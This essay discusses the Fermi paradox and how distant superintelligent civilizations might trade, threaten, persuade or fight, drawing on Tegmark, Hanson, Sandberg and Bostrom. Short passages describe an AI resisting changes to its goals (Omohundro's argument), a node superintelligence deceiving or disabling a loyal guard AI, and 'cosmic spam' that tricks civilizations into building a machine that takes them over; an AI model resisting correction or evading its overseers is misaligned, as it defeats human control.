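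These replies work only if expansion is easy to see. The best evidence comes from a survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that such civilizations are rare or absent but argues that machines might spread without leaving such a visible trace. It recommends looking for alien artifacts closer to home, for example in existing images of the Moon, and calls this kind of search underdeveloped. Quiet machines could explain why we have seen no one, but only if every expanding civilization is quiet, and Tegmark's point about diversity applies to them too.

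The economist Robin Hanson has an explanation for the empty sky that doesn't require aliens to be quiet. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, if such a civilization expands at nearly the speed of light, the light from its expansion reaches us only just before the civilization does. Anyone who can still ask where the aliens are is therefore likely to see no sign of them.

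The length of the warning depends on how fast the settlers travel. Light from a distance D arrives after D/c years, and settlers moving at speed v arrive after D/v. If we ignore the expansion of space, aliens who set out from a billion light-years away at 99% of light speed would be visible for about 10 million years before they got here. At half the speed of light they would be visible for a billion years, and at one-third, the speed in Tegmark's star-hopping example, for two billion. Hanson's explanation is therefore convincing only if the fastest designs are practical.

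The positive evidence for loud aliens is that humanity seems to have appeared early. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, while the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. If planets around those stars can support life, most civilizations should arise much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues propose that these later civilizations can't arise because loud aliens will have taken the available space by then. Any civilization that finds itself in an empty universe must therefore have appeared before that happened.

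This matters for the distance argument because a billion light-years is about 10^25 metres, well inside the range that Tegmark considers improbable. Hanson offers a reason to give that range more weight, but it is not decisive. Aaronson observes that the future civilizations would contain vastly more experiences than exist today, so it is odd that ours should be among the few from before the expansion. Hanson simply takes it as given that we are the kind of observers we are.

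### Hard steps and the Great Filter

Hanson's argument also relies on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* summarizes the model, in which intelligence requires a few intrinsically unlikely events that happen at random times, while all other steps are quick. Most planets become uninhabitable before all these events happen. Where they all do happen, the last tends to come late. This fits Earth, where life began at least 3.5 billion years ago and has perhaps a billion years left before the Sun boils the oceans.

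Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes one way this could work, in which complex life appeared late because the planet's environment took billions of years to become suitable for it. The same article nevertheless describes the hard-steps model as attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why we see nobody else.

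If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence should be more common than Tegmark supposes. But this changes the odds that we are alone only slightly if the origin of life is as uncertain as Sandberg and colleagues think. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell only from 38% to 32%. If life also starts easily, something else has to explain why we have seen no sign of other civilizations.

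Hanson calls that something the Great Filter, a step between dead matter and space-settling life that almost nothing gets past. The filter may lie behind us. Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once and took a very long time, and one of his candidates is the move from simple cells to the complex cells of plants and animals, which took about 1.8 billion years. Or the filter may lie ahead, in which case nearly every civilization at our stage fails before it can spread. Bostrom thinks a dangerous technology that almost every civilization eventually discovers is a more plausible filter than asteroids or supervolcanoes, which some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape. He includes superintelligence with destructive goals among the risks, but a machine that destroyed its makers might then spread through space, which would leave the silence unexplained.

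For this reason Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, the origin of life could hardly be the filter, and the danger would more likely lie ahead. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would rule out more of the earlier steps. Tegmark supports the searches for extraterrestrial life but is likewise "secretly hoping that they'll all fail".

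The silence is not a bad sign for our future, however. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much the empty sky should change the estimate for each factor in the Drake equation. Their median estimate for the share of planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence used. The median lifetime of a civilization fell by about half at most. The empty sky mostly lowers the estimates that were least certain to begin with, and those concern steps already in our past. This would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about those steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Discovering independent life elsewhere could narrow it considerably. Even if there is a filter in our past, there may be another ahead.

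### What follows if we might be alone

Tegmark draws a moral conclusion that holds even if we are probably not alone. Many people assume that human extinction would matter little on a cosmic scale because other civilizations would carry on, or might even bring life back to our Solar System. He calls this the Star Trek assumption and considers it dangerous because it encourages recklessness. He argues that unless we can rule out being alone, we ought to be cautious, because our extinction might leave nobody to enjoy the observable universe. A 10% chance of being alone would be enough for this argument, and most of the estimates above are much higher.

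The conclusion is weaker if Hanson is right, because others would eventually settle much of the space that we left empty. We would lose only what humanity would have done differently with its share. Aaronson concludes that anyone who wants life from Earth to spread should start sooner, since we might have only a few hundred million years before competitors arrive. That would still leave time for the sort of delay that Ord thinks worthwhile if it makes the venture safer.

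In both the book and the excerpt published in Discover, Tegmark favours embracing technology "with caution, foresight and careful planning" rather than giving it up. Without better technology, an asteroid, a supervolcano or the ageing Sun will eventually wipe us out. With it, life could last for billions of years, though it could also destroy itself much earlier.

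## How distant superintelligences might trade, threaten, persuade or fight

A civilization spread across space can't send messages faster than light, which limits how it thinks as well as how it governs itself. Tegmark starts with a fly, which can dodge a swatting hand because signals travel a shorter distance in its small body. Larger minds think more slowly for the same reason. Light crosses the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, so an Earth-sized computer could have many thoughts per second involving all its parts. A computer as wide as the Earth's orbit could have one about every 17 minutes, and a galaxy-sized mind one every 100,000 years. A mind a billion light-years across would have about ten thoughts in total before dark energy broke it up. Ord's figures support that estimate. Light leaving now can cross only 16.5 billion light-years, measured at today's distances, which is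 enough for sixteen one-way trips across such a mind, or eight round trips.

Tegmark therefore expects future life to do most of its computing locally, as bodies already do. A person blinks within a tenth of a second because a small circuit handles the reflex without waiting for the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg also thinks merging everything into one galactic mind would be inefficient. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he points out that if one side of an intergalactic civilization makes a deal with aliens, the other side may not hear of it for a billion years, and by then it may have made a conflicting deal.

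### What a hub could offer its nodes

Suppose a central superintelligence (the hub) wants distant settlements (its nodes) to cooperate. On Earth, trade often provides the incentive. Tegmark imagines that mining a kilogram of silver costs as much as mining 300 kilograms of copper in one region, but only as much as mining 100 kilograms in another. If the regions swap 200 kilograms of copper for one kilogram of silver, each saves the cost of mining 100 kilograms of copper.

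A superintelligence that could turn any matter into any other could make silver out of copper instead of trading for it. Tegmark guesses that information would be almost the only thing worth sending over long distances. The exception is matter for huge projects, such as pulling galaxies together against dark energy. This matter could be sent in any form, even as a beam of energy. The most valuable information would be results that take a long computation to produce, such as proofs, algorithms, designs and answers to scientific questions. Some civilizations might also buy entertainment, perhaps with a cosmic version of bitcoin.

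A hub could also offer its nodes defence, or backup copies of their minds that would survive after the nodes ran out of energy. In return, the nodes could work on problems whose answers the hub was willing to wait thousands or millions of years for.

The market for information might be smaller than this suggests. If technology levels off, as Tegmark expects, the nodes will eventually have no engineering left to learn from the hub. A node 50,000 light-years from the hub would also wait at least 100,000 years to receive anything it ordered, and whoever sends first has no quick remedy if the other side doesn't deliver. Proofs suit these conditions better than most goods because the buyer can check a proof without trusting the seller, although the buyer can also share it freely with everyone else.

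### The guard and the supernova

Rome's armies also took a long time to reach distant provinces, so it relied on local troops and loyal officials to punish disobedience. Tegmark suggests that a hub could station a guard AI near each node, one so simple that it would be completely loyal.

The guard's weapon would be a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, which can weigh more than the Sun while being smaller than the Earth. A white dwarf explodes as a supernova if its mass passes about 1.4 times that of the Sun, the Chandrasekhar limit. The hub would position one just below this limit near the node. The guard would check that the node had delivered its monthly quota of proofs or cosmic bitcoins. If it hadn't, the guard would throw enough matter onto the white dwarf to make it explode.

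The hub could attack a civilization that filled a galaxy by placing many compact objects in tight orbits around the galaxy's central black hole. Colliding them would turn them into gas, which would feed the black hole until it became a quasar. Tegmark thinks this could make much of the galaxy uninhabitable. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes a more limited effect, in which a wind from the quasar strips planets of their atmospheres and sterilizes large regions of the inner galaxy. The loss of atmospheres would not affect machines living in open space.

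Tegmark doesn't examine how these threats could fail. Carrying out the threat would destroy the proofs, computers and matter that the hub wanted. An automatic guard makes the threat believable, since nobody has to decide to go through with it, but it also removes the chance to correct a mistake. A guard that checks once a month makes 12 million checks in a million years. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 1% over that time, it must wrongly report a missed delivery less than once in 1.2 billion checks.

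The guard also has to outwit a superintelligence. It is meant to be simple so that it stays loyal, but a simple machine that can check a proof would still struggle to detect deception. The node could forge its payments, disable the guard, remove matter from the white dwarf or quietly move out of range. A guard clever enough to prevent all this might need another guard to keep it loyal.

A hub 50,000 light-years away also learns of any trouble 50,000 years late, and its new orders take just as long to arrive. The hub may no longer exist by then. When Sandberg studied how long past civilizations lasted, he found that their risk of collapse stayed roughly constant as they aged. If something similar applies to hubs, many will disappear while their guards are still collecting payments for them.

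Tegmark leaves open whether rewards or threats would prevail, because physics seems to allow both and the outcome depends on the goals of those involved. Over long distances, the practical problems favour rewards, because an outdated threat can destroy a solar system while an outdated reward only wastes some effort. But rewards work only on nodes that still want something from the hub.

### When two civilizations meet

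Civilizations that arose independently share no hub. Tegmark doubts that we have neighbours within reach, but he thinks that some expanding civilizations will meet if the cosmos is large enough. He argues that war between them is less likely than war between today's civilizations. Europeans were able to conquer Africa and the Americas because they had better technology. Two superintelligent civilizations would probably have reached the technological limits set by physics long before they met, so neither could easily conquer the other.

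They might also have little reason to try. If both want to prove beautiful theorems and invent clever algorithms, they can share their results and both benefit, because a civilization keeps any information it gives away.

Unlike information, matter that one civilization uses is not available to another, and Tegmark treats matter as the main resource for advanced life. Two civilizations that both want theorems don't need to care which of them owns a galaxy, as long as its computers are proving theorems. If one wants theorems and the other wants as many happy citizens as possible, they have to divide the galaxy or fight over it. The argument from information therefore works only if their goals are similar. Tegmark states this condition but gives little reason to expect it to hold.

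Not everyone agrees that technology will level off before civilizations meet. Sandberg describes a bet between Ord, who thought technological progress would have ended by the time we met aliens, and the late Peter Eckersley, who thought it wouldn't have. Sandberg sees evidence for both views. A laser-driven sail may have a best possible design that engineers can find. But each extra bit of information in a design doubles the number of possibilities, so perhaps nobody will ever find the best software or the best society. Two civilizations with equally good engines could therefore still differ greatly in strategic skill.

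### Whether attackers have the advantage

Even equal technology wouldn't guarantee peace. If each side can destroy the other with a surprise attack, each has a reason to strike first. Peace depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and Sandberg thinks this changes with distance. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are dangerous. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. Better engines could later make a whole solar system easy to attack. Between stars the advantage may shift back to the defender, though Sandberg is unsure. On the largest scales the expansion of space prevents the two sides from reaching each other.

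His example of an extreme weapon is a Dyson sphere covered in lasers, which could boil a planet many light-years away. It would have great difficulty hitting a ship 10 light-years away that changes course at random, because the attacker sees where the ship was 10 years ago and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. Even at one kilometre per second, the ship could by then be anywhere within about 630 million kilometres of where it was seen, four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam wide enough to cover that area, using all the Sun's power, would deliver about 300 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

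Sandberg concludes that distance makes space safer for anyone who keeps moving. But planets, stars and Dyson spheres follow predictable paths, and a civilization that wants as much energy as possible will depend on them. Such a civilization could survive an attack as a scattered fleet and still lose nearly everything it had built.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. Natural selection and technology would turn the settlers into different species with different minds, emotions and lifespans, and their politics and religions would diverge. Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people need a powerful government, a "Leviathan", to save them from a war of all against all, and argues that no government could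 keep order across interstellar distances. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He accepts that any plan for humanity's future in space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but he worries that such arguments will delay or prevent people from flourishing there. Sandberg also rejects the conclusion that everyone should stay on one planet, since a planet can't move out of the way of an attack.

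Distance, however, hinders governing more than destroying. A government needs up-to-date information and has to intervene repeatedly, while an attacker may need only one accurate strike on a fixed target. Settlements could therefore be too far apart to share a government but close enough to destroy each other's planets. Torres's argument is strongest for neighbouring solar systems whose populations depend on fixed sites, and weakest for mobile populations or distant galaxies.

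Equal strength does not remove every motive for war either. Sandberg imagines a civilization that cares above all about preventing suffering. It might try to take resources from a neighbour it believed was causing pain, even if the neighbour insisted its people's lives were good overall.

### Persuasion and cosmic spam

Sandberg suggests that the more an attacker knows about a target, the less energy the attack takes. An attacker who doesn't know where the target is has to blow up the whole area, while one who knows its exact position can use a laser, and one who knows what the target believes can send a letter that wins it over. Sandberg therefore worries more about computer viruses and clever ideas than about explosions.

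Tegmark presents persuasion more favourably. Some advanced civilizations may be open-minded enough to change their goals when they hear a good argument. If two of them meet, the more persuasive one's goals spread through the other's territory at the speed of light, faster than any settler can travel. Tegmark calls this voluntary and says it leaves the converts better off. He doesn't say whether they are better off by their old standards or their new ones.

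Chapter 7 of the book gives a reason to expect more resistance. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal will try to keep it, since a version with different goals would no longer pursue the original one. Tegmark compares this to being offered a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones. You would presumably refuse it. An AI that reasons this way would treat an argument for new goals as a threat.

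But Tegmark doubts that goals are so secure. An AI that learns more about the world may find that its goal makes no sense. For example, an AI told to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven might discover that souls don't exist. People also drop many of their childhood goals as they learn more. So an outsider could change a civilization's goals by exposing a mistake behind them. This would be harder with a civilization that had studied the world for millions of years, because it would probably have found most such mistakes already.

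Civilizations can also use messages to deceive. The roboticist Hans Moravec described what Tegmark calls cosmic spam, a broadcast that tricks young civilizations into building a superintelligent machine that then takes them over. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, people build a machine they don't understand from alien blueprints, and Tegmark advises against doing the same. He thinks advanced civilizations have little reason not to try this trick, since they may have no other way to expand into most of the galaxies their signals can reach.

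Tegmark thinks that using up distant galaxies for computation would work especially well in places that only broadcast spam can reach, although it would leave the original inhabitants with nothing. By Ord's figures, settlers travelling at a constant half of light speed could send results home from galaxies up to 5.5 billion light-years away. A broadcast would extend that distance to about 8.2 billion light-years.

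Unlike settlers, spam needs someone to receive it and build the machine. If technological life is as rare as Tegmark believes, a broadcast will cross billions of galaxies without reaching anyone who could be tricked. The danger is greatest if civilizations are common, which he considers unlikely.

### Land grabs and death bubbles

No argument will persuade a civilization whose goals are effectively fixed, which Tegmark compares to a fundamentalist cult or a spreading virus. A civilization that expects an uncooperative neighbour has a strong reason to claim empty space first. Dark energy gives even a civilization without rivals a reason to expand quickly, so rapid expansion reveals little about a neighbour's intentions.

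Tegmark thinks even a neighbour that wanted to turn everything into paper clips would be better than a "death bubble". Space might be able to change into a different state, as water does when it freezes. A bubble of the new state would probably grow at the speed of light and destroy every elementary particle it reached. Nobody could fight or reason with it, and nobody would see it coming, because its light would arrive no sooner than the bubble did.

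Dark energy is the only protection, because a bubble that forms beyond the edge of the reachable region will never arrive here. If dark energy is weakening, bubbles from farther away could get here. If anyone managed to use a bubble as a weapon, dark energy would also limit its reach. Sandberg calls even this doomsday weapon "only a local problem", although it would destroy everything within that reach.

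### Cooperation without a ruler

Civilizations might follow shared rules even if nobody could enforce them everywhere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These beings could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the cosmos may be infinite. Its members could be bitter enemies, a single unified power, or something in between.

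Members of the host that meet could develop norms much as people do. Bostrom also suggests that members could coordinate without meeting, by modelling one another's choices. For example, one member might want humanity to behave in a certain way because another member predicts humanity's behaviour and acts on that prediction. He concludes that we have both selfish and moral reasons to build superintelligence that respects the host's norms, although nobody knows what those norms are.

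*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether civilizations could form norms either through contact or by modelling each other. Long delays could make each contact a one-off, so neither side could rely on a reputation built through repeated dealings. Civilizations that meet at a border can check what happens there, but not deep inside each other's territory. Modelling avoids the delay, but it works only if the civilizations think alike.

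Suppose two civilizations can't communicate, and each can spend one unit of effort to give the other a benefit worth three. Each saves a unit by refusing, whatever the other does. But suppose their reasoning is so similar that their choices match with probability p, and each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Then helping has an expected value of 3p − 1 and refusing 3(1 − p), so helping is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two civilizations with different evolutionary histories may not be that similar, and they may not accept this way of reasoning at all.

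In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) expects advanced AIs to be cooperative because evolution often rewards cooperation. In his example, a forager who has had a lucky day saves the life of one who has found nothing by sharing food she has little use for. When their luck reverses, the other returns the favour and both survive, whereas foragers who never share die when their luck runs out.

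Sharing is easy when extra resources bring little extra benefit, which Vallstrom argues is normal. Human well-being, for instance, rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For a civilization with similar preferences, growing from one galaxy to 10 billion would take about 33 doublings. The last would require 5 billion more galaxies and add no more benefit than the first, which required one. Vallstrom concludes that advanced civilizations may have no reason to settle whole galaxies. They might instead form groups that share information, so that no member has to repeat another's explorations.

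Vallstrom's foragers cooperate because they will meet again, whereas distant civilizations might meet only once. His argument about resources also depends on what a civilization wants. He finds diminishing returns in scientific research and in hard computing problems, so even a civilization devoted to proving theorems might eventually stop expanding. A civilization that wanted as many good lives as possible would keep expanding, because twice as much matter could support twice as many lives. It would have a strong reason to take the galaxies left empty by neighbours that had stopped expanding.
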